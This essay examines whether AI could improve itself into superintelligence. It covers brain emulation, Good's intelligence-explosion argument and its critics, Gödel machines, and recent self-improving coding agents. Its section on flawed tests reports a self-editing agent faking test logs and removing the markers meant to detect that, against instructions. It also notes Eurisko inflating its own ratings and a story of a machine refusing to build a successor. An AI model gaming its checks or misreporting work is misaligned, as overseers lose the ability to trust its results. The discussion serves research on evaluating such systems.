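An employer who needed another engineer could copy a good one, so competition would push wages down to roughly the cost of running an em, which could be very low. At the brain's energy efficiency, the electricity for an hour of em thought would cost a fifth of a cent, although the hardware would cost more. Ems would work most of the time. Some would make short-lived copies of themselves for a single task, and others would retire to slower, cheaper hardware. Ems who worked together would crowd into a few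 dense cities, because they would think so fast that a message to the far side of the Earth would seem to take over a minute each way. Humans who had investments would live off them.

Hanson expects this economy to double every month or so. Much of the growth would come from copying, because factories could produce workers as quickly as machines. To an em running 1,000 times faster than a human, a month would feel like 83 years, so growth would seem slower than it does to people today, whose economy doubles in a little over 20 years. The era might last only a year or two, which ems would experience as one or two thousand years.

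The main objection is that other kinds of AI will probably arrive first. Hanson asked AI researchers how far their fields had come in 20 years, and the typical answer was 5–10% of the way to human ability. That pace suggested the rest would take centuries, but this now looks far too pessimistic, given what AI can already do in mathematics. Sandberg and Bostrom expected partial results from brain research to be useful in AI, so progress on emulation could also put other AI further ahead. Hanson's economics might still be right about a world where emulation came first, but that world has become much less likely.

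### Are today's neural networks brain-like?

If emulations arrive too late, developers might speed up existing neural networks instead. These resemble brains in that both consist of simple units joined by connections of varying strength, and both take a similar number of steps in a row. A large language model might pass each token through 100 layers, and a neuron firing 100 times a second allows about 100 steps in a second of thought. The fly vision model suggests that the resemblance can go deeper. Its makers trained it much as developers train other AI, and its units came to behave like the fly's own neurons, although the makers had started with the fly's wiring.

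*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) calls modern AI "fundamentally different" from brains. An ordinary artificial network ranks at or near the bottom of the scales that Zanichelli and colleagues use to rate brain models. Its wiring is artificial, its units are all of one type, and it has no signalling chemicals and little or no sense of time. It is also smaller than a human brain, which by Bostrom's figures has 500 trillion synapses, 500 times the number of weights in a trillion-weight model.

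The difference in learning probably matters most in practice. A person's synapses change throughout life. A language model can refer back to the text so far, and a scaffold can save notes for it, but its weights would be the same after a thousand years of work.

Language models are therefore only loosely brain-like, and it is hard to say what speeding one up would produce. An emulation of a good scientist would start with abilities people already understood, so its makers would only have to add speed. Language models already write hundreds of times faster than people speak, but they make mistakes that a careful person would not. Running one ten times faster would give it more time to check its work, but it might miss the same mistakes again.

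## Why would a smarter machine build a smarter one still?

Running a mind faster doesn't change its abilities, but recursive self-improvement, the other route to superintelligence, would, because each AI would help design a better successor. Good's 1965 paper is the usual source for the idea, but he had already proposed it twice. Stafforini's collection of quotations on the subject includes a passage from Good's IBM lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). In it, Good says that once a machine is good enough, people can set it to design an even better one, and an "explosion" will "clearly occur".

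*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) describes the stages by which one machine could lead to a better one. Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Spending many times as much would probably produce one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and a small percentage more would produce a baby Newton. People would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good called the resulting progress "explosive", meaning far faster than any science had ever progressed.

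### Good's argument, step by step

The 1965 version takes up only a few lines. It has four steps:

1. A machine can far surpass any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Each new machine could do the same again, and machines would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow from building an ultraintelligent machine, but two of the four steps in his argument have gaps. The first step supposes that people will manage to build a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. The second, that designing machines is one of those activities, is hard to dispute. The gaps are in the third step, that such a machine could design even better machines, and the fourth, that an explosion would then follow.

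The gap in step 3 is that Good compares the machine with individual people rather than with the whole team that designs such machines. Good had a possible answer in his 1962 essay, where he pointed out that machines could communicate much faster than a human committee. Enough of them might replace the whole team. But the argument would then depend on how well a large organisation of machines works, which is an empirical question.

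Suppose the machine does outperform the whole team. As Chalmers (2010) explains in *The Singularity*, it can then design something better than anything the team could design. The team designed the machine, so the machine can design something better than itself.

That reasoning is valid, but it covers only one round. For the series to continue, the successor must also be a better designer than its predecessor, and the series will go far only if the gains don't shrink too quickly. The first three steps guarantee neither condition.

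Good seems to have known this. He also uses the word "unquestionably" in the 1962 essay, but about a page later he concedes that machine intelligence might have a "ceiling". He thought it "odds on" that there was none, which is a much weaker claim than "unquestionably". In a note he added that a brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, like a company that has grown too large.

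### Building an equal and building a superior

In 1962 the British scientist B. V. Bowden said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, because it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that anyone who could build one could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the price.

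This is true only if the method that produces an equal can be improved to produce something smarter. Chalmers calls such a method "extendible". He points out that human reproduction isn't extendible, because better sex doesn't produce smarter children. Whole brain emulation has the same limitation, since a more exact copy of a scientist is not a cleverer scientist. Ordinary programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are extendible. For example, a developer who has trained a system to human level can change the learning algorithm or train for longer, and there is no obvious reason why the results should stop improving at exactly the human level.

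Some people have doubted that a maker could produce something cleverer than itself. W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and animals), considered a version of this doubt from an old argument for the existence of God. Ashby (1956) answered that a machine that learns from experience can show more "design" than its designer put in, because its environment supplies the rest.

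For example, AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind announced in 2017, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games. Within three days it played far better than any human, including the people who built it.

AlphaGo Zero shows that people can build machines superior to them in at least one field. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped exactly at the upper limit of possible intelligence. Good's 1962 note gives ordinary reasons why human brains might have stopped growing, such as the risk of becoming top-heavy, and these would not apply to a computer. But AlphaGo Zero cannot design anything, and Good's argument requires a machine that is better than people at designing.

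### One improvement and a long series

Chalmers divides the argument into three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
3. Soon after that, there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

"Soon after" means within decades. Each premise also has the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops a system from using its ability to create other systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

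The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Let G(x) be the intelligence of a system x, and let G′(x) be the intelligence of the best system that x could create. The thesis says that if a is more intelligent than b, then

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b).

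Suppose that humans score 100 on some scale and can build a machine that scores 110. Because this machine is 10% more intelligent than its makers, the thesis implies that the best machine it can build is at least 10% better than the best they can build, so it scores at least 121. That machine can in turn build one that scores at least 133. The series doesn't have to be endless, since after 49 generations the score is already over 100 times the human one.

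If the gains halve each time, a 10% improvement leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is still smarter than the one that built it, but scores that start at 100 never pass 122. Smarter machines could therefore always build smarter ones without ever becoming much smarter than the first.

Chalmers admits that his thesis depends on the scale used to measure intelligence, which matters because intelligence has no agreed unit. If someone replaces each score with its logarithm, then 100, 110 and 121 become 2, 2.041 and 2.083. The first machine is now 2.07% more intelligent than its makers, but it builds one only 2.03% more intelligent than itself, so the thesis is false for the same machines.

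Chalmers avoids the problem by replacing "intelligence" with a capacity that helps to produce more of itself, such as programming ability. The question is then whether the capacities people care about would rise with it. He considers this plausible for scientific ability and much less so for wisdom.

His evidence for proportionality is rather weak. He observes that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet Turing could design a computer and the average human could design nothing important. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Intelligence is also not the same as the ability to design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and designed no computers, while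 the machines Turing designed could not design anything. Thorstad is right, because the thesis requires that a small advantage always matters a great deal, and the Turing example shows only that it sometimes does.

Chalmers thinks motivation is the most likely obstacle. People might prevent the work, or an AI might decide that creating a successor was not in its interests. Good mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good suggested that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. Chalmers adds that a single AI that greatly valued creating successors might be enough to overcome the obstacle, provided that it came first, because AIs that already existed might stop it.

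### Thorstad: improvements become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are near the surface and easy to fool, but the rest are deeper and shrewder, so each catch takes longer. He cites the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research, which fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Each doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip has also taken more research than the last.

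He thinks handing the research to AI would not solve this, because the difficulty lies in the problems, not the researchers. He grants that an AI might keep up better with a large body of knowledge. But any sensible researcher makes the easiest discoveries first, and even a small rise in difficulty adds up over many rounds of self-improvement.

He also argues that people who expect an explosion wrongly assume that the early part of a growth curve shows how the rest will go. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population that reached infinity in 2026. The curve matched past growth quite well, but growth later slowed, and in 2026 there are about eight billion people.

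These are good reasons not to assume that rapid growth will last, but weaker reasons to expect it to stop early. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for decades, even as the research became harder, because companies kept spending more on it. In the self-improvement loop, each better AI supplies more and better research effort, so the result depends on whether effort grows faster than difficulty. Thorstad argues that the burden of proof is on those who say it would, since they predict a very unusual kind of growth that would have to continue over several orders of magnitude. He doesn't show that difficulty would grow faster.

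One of his other arguments has the same problem with scales as Chalmers's thesis. He cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. But chess ratings are designed so that every 400 points multiply the odds of winning by ten, so a program whose rating rises linearly is improving its odds against any fixed opponent exponentially. Whether the returns look poor depends on whether intelligence is measured by the rating or by the odds of winning.

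Thorstad allows that harder problems may not seriously threaten research that takes AI only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, which answers recent criticism from philosophers, argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable but that it is credible that recursive self-improvement could change what AI can do within a short time. These positions are close, because Thorstad argues against a long series of improvements and his case has little force against a short one.

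### Chollet: brains do not do it alone

In 2017 François Chollet, an AI researcher who later devised the first ARC test, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky replied in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which quotes the essay at length.

Chollet's most theoretical claim was that general intelligence does not exist. He based it on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. He argued that intelligence is instead specialized for particular problems, such as living as an octopus or as a human.

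Yudkowsky answered with a coin that may be biased. An old rule due to Laplace says that after M heads and N tails, the chance of heads on the next toss is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule puts the probability of another head at 5/6. If every sequence of tosses were equally likely, the rule would be useless, because even a thousand heads in a row would reveal nothing about the next toss. The theorem averages over worlds like that. In a world with regularities, Laplace's rule learns the bias of any coin, and a person does even better by noticing patterns the rule misses, such as strict alternation. Some methods are therefore more general than others in the real world. Humans, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon, although nothing in their evolution prepared them for it.

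Chollet's stronger claim is that most of what people call human intelligence is in a culture's books, tools and institutions. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago had much the same brain as a gifted person today, but no writing and perhaps 5,000 words. Billions of people working over thousands of years may eventually produce an AI smarter than any of them, but he argued that this AI could no more produce a better one by itself than a single person could. He pointed out that people with extremely high IQs do not take over the world or solve all the outstanding problems.

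Yudkowsky replied that humans all have the same basic design and vary within a narrow range. The cleverest chimpanzee has never built a rocket, but we can't infer from this what humans can build. He also used AlphaGo Zero against the point about culture. Humans keep a vast record of past Go games, and masters pass their skill on to children. No human could reinvent all that knowledge and then beat a professional, but AlphaGo Zero did so in three days.

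Go is a favourable case, though. Its rules are fixed and every game has a definite winner, so the program could generate its own experience as fast as its chips allowed. An AI that redesigns AI has to train the new version to find out whether it is better, which takes compute and time. Yudkowsky accepts that such constraints would slow progress somewhat, and suggests that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster, progress might be only 50 times faster.

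Chollet's argument from culture also has less force against language models than against a brain in a jungle, because developers train them on a large part of what people have written. His objection still applies to going further, since the models would have to add to that culture and some additions take experiments. This is a good reason to expect self-improvement to be slower, but not to think it impossible.

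### Hanson: one project or the whole economy

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about self-improvement in 2008 on a blog they both wrote for. Hanson thinks progress comes from many small innovations spread across the economy, and that a single project is unlikely to outgrow everyone else. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) gives a version of the argument that he attributes to Hanson, but warns that Hanson has not confirmed it. In this version, the world economy already consists of intelligent agents who reinvest what they gain, and it has grown roughly exponentially. One AI would add little to an economy of more than seven billion people, and AI would raise the growth rate gradually as it took over more of the work.

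Hanson still expects fast change, with an economy of ems doubling every month or so. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether the loop could run inside one project.

In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes a related example from the technologist Ramez Naam. Intel uses computers to design its processors, and faster processors let it run better simulations and automate more of the next design. Intel has been improving itself in this way for decades without any explosion. Chollet made a similar point about factories that build manufacturing robots and about science as a whole.

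Yudkowsky's best reply is that all these loops depend on human brains, which do not improve. Agriculture, science and computers brought enormous gains, but nobody could use them to enlarge their brain or speed up their neurons. Intel's simulations ran faster each year, but its engineers thought at the same speed. An AI could use its gains to improve the part of itself that does the thinking.

He also cites a chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online with the help of four chess masters. The crowd lost despite having thousands of times as much brain matter, so human minds evidently don't combine well. But a chess game is close to the worst case for a crowd, because the moves have to be made one after another. The work of designing a chip or training an AI is much easier to divide.

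Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how much of the field's progress one AI would supply. If an AI contributes 5% of the progress in AI research, making it 20% more productive speeds up the field by 1%. If it contributes 90%, the same improvement speeds up the field by 18%. Hanson's picture fits the first case and Yudkowsky's the second, and a field could move from one to the other. Even in the second case, a project would get far ahead of its rivals only if they could not copy its methods or build AI of about the same quality. It would also still depend on other companies for chips and electricity.

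### What human evolution suggests

Yudkowsky's main evidence against early diminishing returns is the evolution of humans. Humans share about 95% of their genetic material with chimpanzees, so a fairly small change in design separates a species that uses sticks to catch termites from one that builds spacecraft.

Yudkowsky also looks at how long the steps took. *Australopithecus*, an upright ape, lived about four million years ago and had a brain of roughly 450 cubic centimetres. *Homo erectus* appeared about two million years ago, with perhaps 900, and *Homo sapiens* about 300,000 years ago, with about 1,350. If each advance had been ten times harder than the last, the second step would have taken 20 million years, but it took less than two million. He calls this summary "incredibly oversimplified", but reaches much the same conclusion in a longer analysis.

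Another argument draws on human evolution. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so natural selection should enlarge a brain only until the benefit of more tissue no longer outweighs the energy it needs. The brains of human ancestors kept growing for millions of years. Yudkowsky infers that extra tissue kept becoming more valuable, presumably because the brain's organisation was improving at the same time. But brains could also have kept growing because energy became easier to get, for example through cooking, which lets people get more energy from the same food.

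Evolution also provides limited evidence about self-improvement, because *Homo erectus* did not design *Homo sapiens*. Natural selection produced both, and it did not become more intelligent as brains did. The fossils suggest that better designs were not very far apart, at least up to the human level. But they provide no direct evidence on the proportionality thesis, which claims that a smarter designer finds the next design sooner.

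Much of what humans can do and chimpanzees can't, such as building spacecraft, also came long after the human brain evolved. People with essentially modern brains used stone tools for most of the past 300,000 years. The change in the brain made it possible to accumulate knowledge, but doing so took a very long time, as Chollet would expect. An AI trained on human writing would not have to repeat that wait, but learning what humans already know would not by itself give it a second gain of the same kind.

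Finally, only a species whose ancestors took all these steps could study the question, so the human record may look smoother than a typical one. Many other lineages of intelligent animals, such as elephants and dolphins, never went as far.

### What would refute each step

| Step | How well supported | A finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A machine can match people at every intellectual task | Well supported in principle, because the brain appears to be a physical system | Some part of human thought depends on a process that no machine can reproduce |
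| The methods that produce an equal also produce a superior | Well supported in single fields, such as Go | AI reaches human level in field after field and then stalls there, whatever developers change |
| The superior outperforms the whole research field at designing AI | An open empirical question | Thousands of copies of an AI better than any individual researcher barely speed up the field |
| The gains do not shrink too quickly from one generation to the next | The least supported | Each AI-designed generation helps less with the next, on several different measures |
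| People and machines let the series continue | Depends on choices | A lasting ban, or capable AIs that decline to build successors |

Even if the first three steps hold, the fourth could fail. Machines would then be better than people at designing machines but would soon have little left to improve. Yudkowsky compares the possibilities to a nuclear chain reaction, which depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction grows if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. Enrico Fermi's team started the first artificial chain reaction in Chicago in 1942 with a k of only 1.0006. Fermi had worked out in advance which layer of uranium would push k past 1, because he understood how neutrons and uranium atoms behave. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence.

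## How could an AI understand and change its own design?

An AI could improve its own design by proving in advance that a change will help, or by trying the change and measuring the result. Early theorists were more interested in proof, because it would let an AI rewrite itself without making mistakes. The self-improving systems built in the 2020s rely on measurement, which lets them make progress even though neither the AI nor its makers understand most of what goes on inside the model.

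### One turn of the loop

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a coding agent that edits its own program. (An agent is a language model that works through a scaffold and takes many steps towards a goal.) Each turn of the loop has the same steps:

1. Choose a parent. The system keeps an archive of earlier versions and picks one to modify, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
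2. Find a weakness. The chosen version reads the records of its own test results and proposes one feature to add.
3. Make the change. It treats the proposal as an ordinary programming task and edits a copy of its own code.
4. Test the copy. The copy attempts 10 programming problems, and 50 more if it does well enough on those.
5. Keep or discard it. A copy that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system discards the rest.
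6. Repeat.

The system made 80 new versions in about two weeks, working on two at a time, so each pair took roughly eight hours. Keeping the weaker versions proved useful, because two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents.

### What an AI can change

The same steps can apply to other parts of an AI system. The times below are rough. People did most of the work behind the last two examples, so those rows show how much such a change can add, not what an AI has achieved by itself.

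| What changes | Time per turn | An example of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | Minutes to hours | From 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a programming test, over 80 versions |
| Program code for training and running AI | Hours to days | 1% off the training time of Google's Gemini models |
| Training data and method | Days | From 60% to 72.5% on common-sense questions |
| Weights | Days to weeks | From random moves to superhuman Go |
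| A whole successor model | Months | From 49% to 81% on SWE-bench in 13 months |
| Chips | About two years | Text 2.4 times as fast |

Changing the scaffold is quick because it requires no training. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a 2026 survey, describes an agent called Live-SWE-agent that extends its own scaffold while working on a task. But a scaffold can only help a model use the abilities it already has.

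Program code includes kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. A better kernel makes training cheaper but doesn't make the trained model smarter.

To find out whether new training data or a new method helps, someone has to train a model with it, usually a small one. In a 2022 method called STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on a set of questions, a program keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers, and the model trains on that reasoning. A small model trained this way scored 72.5% on a test of common sense, compared with 60% after ordinary training.

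Nobody knows what most individual weights do, so developers change them through more training instead of editing them one at a time. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play through changes to its weights alone, while its learning method stayed the same. Some systems also adjust their weights slightly during a single task, which is much faster than the table suggests.

A successor model can have new weights, a different size and a different structure, and it can include every improvement from the faster layers. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% on SWE-bench in October 2024 and that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% in November 2025. Chips take longest to change because a factory has to make them. Each of NVIDIA's last two chip generations could produce text about 2.4 times as fast as the one before, based on the memory-bandwidth ceilings worked out earlier.

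### Proving that a change will help

Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" for a general AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. According to *Seed AI*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, such a program might start with very little intelligence and reach or pass the human level after many rewrites. This assumes the important parts of the program are in code it can read and understand. According to one version of the entry, self-modification might be much harder for neural networks.

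Researchers had already tried to build readable self-improving programs. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko used rules of thumb that could rewrite themselves and other rules. Hall thinks Eurisko and its predecessor, AM, came closer than other early programs to open-ended learning, but both stalled after a promising start. Failures like these led some researchers to call unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy".

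Hall replies that evolution should have had the same problem. Every structure it produces enlarges the space of possible next structures, so it should have stalled at single-celled life, but it didn't. This is a good reason to think that a search can keep finding improvements, but less reason to expect it to find them quickly, since evolution took over three billion years.

The most rigorous version of self-rewriting is the Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed on paper. It has an ordinary problem-solving program and a proof searcher. It starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what is known about its environment, and its utility, which is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

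u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)],

where r(t) is the reward at time t, T is the end of its life, and E means the expected value. The searcher looks for a rewrite together with a proof that

u(rewrite now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching).

The machine makes the change only when it has such a proof. The rewrite can replace any part of the program, including the searcher.

The right-hand side includes the value of rewrites the machine might find later. Suppose a rewrite would raise the expected total from 100 to 110 but delete the searcher, while further searching would raise it to 130. The machine would keep its present code. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite it makes is globally optimal, given its axioms and its initial way of searching.

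The machine has to ignore any improvement that it can't prove useful, and such proofs are very hard to find. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so a change could be useful without the machine being able to prove it. Schmidhuber wasn't worried by this, because if no proof exists, "then humans cannot do much either".

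But people often adopt useful changes without proof. Zhang and colleagues give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool may help the model or interfere with its work, depending on how the model was trained, and the practical way to find out is to try it.

### Why proof makes it hard to trust an equal

A self-improving AI that relied on proof would also have trouble with its successors. Suppose that agent A takes an action only after proving, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build agent B, which follows the same rule with the same axioms but thinks faster. A can't work out in advance everything that B will do, or there would be little point in building B. So A needs a general guarantee:

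if T proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only if it can also prove S, even though the quoted claim looks obvious to anyone who trusts T. A can therefore have the guarantee only for actions that its own axioms already prove safe. To have the guarantee for every possible action, T would have to prove that all of them are safe, which would make the proofs worthless.

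The case where S is "0 = 1" shows why. The guarantee "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to saying that T is consistent, and Gödel had already shown that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

LessWrong's *Tiling agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle. A could avoid it by giving B weaker axioms, which A's own axioms can prove reliable. B would then have to give its own successor even weaker axioms, so each generation could prove less than the one before. MIRI's *New report* (2015) presents the wider problem of how an agent can reason reliably about its future versions as one part of making an intelligence explosion safe.

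In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take up Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch proofs that certain agents of this kind would have no reason to modify themselves. The proofs assume that an agent's rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks. One also assumes that the agent's separate decisions never work against each other, which Demski and colleagues call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption".

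Löb's theorem limits how certain earlier AIs in a series could be about later ones, but it doesn't limit how capable the series could become, because an agent willing to act on 99.9% confidence could build successors without any of these proofs. Small risks also add up over a long series. If each of 1,000 rewrites independently has a 0.1% chance of introducing a serious fault, there is a 63% chance that at least one does.

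### Testing changes without understanding them

Experiments with language models gave up proof. The table shows how much of each system was open to change.

| System | What it changed | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Taught Optimizer, 2023 | A program that asks a model for better code | The model and the scoring |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | Separate programs, such as kernels and schedulers | The models and the scoring |
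| Darwin Gödel Machine, 2025 | The agent's own code | The model, the tests, the choice of parents and the method for proposing changes |
| Hyperagents, 2026 | The agent's own code and the method for proposing changes | The model, the tests and the choice of parents |

The Self-Taught Optimizer, by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, started with a short "improver" program. Given a program and a way to score it, the improver used a language model to write better versions and returned the best one. The team then ran the improver on its own code, scoring each new improver by how well it improved other programs. With GPT-4, the improvers got better, and the model came up with known search strategies such as genetic algorithms. With the weaker GPT-3.5, they got worse, so the loop worked only if the model was already good enough.

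Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on one program at a time. Gemini models generate edits, an automatic test scores the results, and the best programs become the starting points for further edits. It made one kernel in Gemini's training 23% faster, which cut total training time by about 1%. By Amdahl's formula, that kernel must have taken up about 5% of the training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that much. Another of its programs, which schedules work in data centres, recovered about 0.7% of Google's computing capacity.

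AlphaEvolve can go on to optimise the next kernel, but the possible gain from each one is similarly limited. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) still considers AlphaEvolve the clearest existing example of AI output feeding back into AI development, and reports that by 2026 engineers were using the same approach on the layout of code across whole data centres.

The Darwin Gödel Machine changes its own scaffold but not its underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It started with two simple tools and raised its SWE-bench score from 20% to 50%. Its useful changes included viewing a file by line instead of all at once, replacing short pieces of text instead of whole files, and having another model choose the best of several attempts at a task. In a control experiment where only the original agent made changes, the early gains were good but soon tapered off. The improved versions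 therefore seem to have been better at making improvements.

The final score was close to the 49% that the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had achieved in a scaffold written by Anthropic's engineers. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have scored higher. They also tested the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet in both scaffolds, and it scored 19% in the original and 59.5% in the evolved one. The better model brought no benefit without the evolved scaffold, which suggests that gains in one part of a system can depend on gains in another.

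The Darwin Gödel Machine was tested on programming, and it improves itself by editing its own code, so an agent that scored higher could also be expected to be better at improving itself. An agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at editing its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore let the agent rewrite the part of the program that proposes changes, and tested the agent on other kinds of work.

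One task was to predict whether a conference had accepted a research paper. After 100 turns, the agent's accuracy on papers it had not seen was 71%, compared with 63% for an existing human-designed agent. It had started at zero, but only because it gave its answers in the wrong format, so part of the gain came from learning the format. A second task was to write the scoring rule for training a simulated robot. The agent practised on rules for walking and then had to write one to get the robot's body as high as possible. Its rules usually taught the robot to jump, while a version that people had adapted by hand often got stuck on rules that made the robot stand tall.

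Zhang and colleagues then moved the evolved improvers to a new task, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. They gave each improver 50 turns and did not let it change. The original improver produced no gain in a typical run, while improvers that had evolved on papers and robots produced agents that scored 0.63. Moving only the part that did the earlier tasks gave a gain of 0.10, so nearly all of this result came from the improver. The evolved improvers had added a record of past scores and a memory of what had worked, which are useful for almost any task.

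So the system had become better at improving, but the advantage did not last. When the improvers could keep changing, the score reached 0.64 after 200 turns, barely above the 0.63 that a fixed improver had reached after 50. Agents that started from scratch reached 0.61 after 200 turns, and the difference from 0.64 was not statistically significant. The evolved improvers' main advantage was reaching about the same level sooner. *Hyperagents* states that its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

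A good score can also be a poor guide to which version to build on. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found a mismatch between coding agents' scores and how much further they can improve themselves. A version that scores 45% might have descendants that stall at 46%, while one that scores 40% has descendants that reach 55%. Their system therefore judges a version by how well its descendants perform. This is a small, measured case of Thorstad's objection to Chalmers that being more intelligent is not the same as being better at design.

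### When the test is wrong

Each of these loops improves whatever its test measures. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the agent sometimes wrote a fake log showing that its code had passed tests it had never run. It later read the log and treated the tests as passed. The researchers then added markers to detect faked tool use and asked the system to fix the problem. Some versions fixed it, but others got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite explicit instructions not to. The researchers caught this because the archive recorded every change.

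The problem is older than language models. Eurisko credited rules that helped make valuable discoveries, and one rule gained a high rating by adding its own name to other rules' discoveries.

Some tests are harder to cheat than others. In a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen and colleagues ranked programs that check formal proofs highest, followed by software tests, which are reliable but never cover everything, then AI judges, and finally a model's confidence in its own answer. They found that the best results in self-improvement came from systems that used the more reliable kinds of test. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reached a similar conclusion from 22 domains. Whether a domain had a self-improvement loop depended on whether a machine could check the results, not on whether models were already good at the work.

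Using an AI as the judge widens the range of tasks, but the loop can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of attempts to make one judge more reliable. Rewording the judge's criteria in rounds two to five did not help, and the only gain came from fixing the order in which it had to give its output. The paper recommends letting fixed mechanical checks overrule the judge.

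Having no outside check is worse still. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment called the Mirror Loop, in which models criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds. The amount of new information per round fell by 55%, and most later revisions only reworded earlier ones. A single outside check in the third round was enough to get the models making substantive changes again.

Training on a model's own output can fail in similar ways. A system that rewards confident answers will reinforce confident mistakes. One that writes its own practice problems may settle on a narrow type that earns rewards and stop learning anything new. Chen and colleagues conclude that training loops do degrade when they receive no outside information, but that no practical system has to be cut off completely. Nobody has established how little outside information is enough to prevent the degradation.

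Luck can look like progress too. Suppose that an agent has a 20% chance of solving each of 50 tasks, and that it makes 80 altered copies of itself, but none of the changes has any effect. The best of the 80 copies would still solve about 17 tasks, or roughly 35%. A report that gave only the best score would show a false gain of about 15 percentage points.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's gain on SWE-bench is too large to explain this way, and its makers retested the strongest agents on 200 tasks. But on Polyglot, another programming test, about a third of the apparent gain did not carry over to the full test. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used to compare versions, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full test.

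*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) sets out checks for claims like these, including whether the headline score comes from the same tasks used to select the changes, whether the researchers compared their loop with one that accepted changes at random, and how many times they ran the whole loop from the beginning. *Hyperagents* does well on two of these, since it ran each method five times and kept separate tasks for the final score.

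No test can show that a self-improvement loop is working on the wrong problem. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) discusses an experiment in which AI agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large AI conference. The researchers who had written the papers then graded the agents' work. The agents could build the software for their experiments, but they did not change course when an approach was clearly failing. If agents like these ran a self-improvement loop, they could probably carry out the changes, but they might spend months on a type of change that could not help.

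### Which "self" improves?

Salvaggio also asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. A model that helps train its successor does not change, and the successor has different weights. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and *Hyperagents*, the scaffold changed but the model, which supplied nearly all the ideas, did not. He argues that what a system can do depends on where people draw its boundaries, and that something has to produce the signal that guides each change. He compares a loop that takes in only its own output to a microphone in front of its own speaker, which soon produces only noise.

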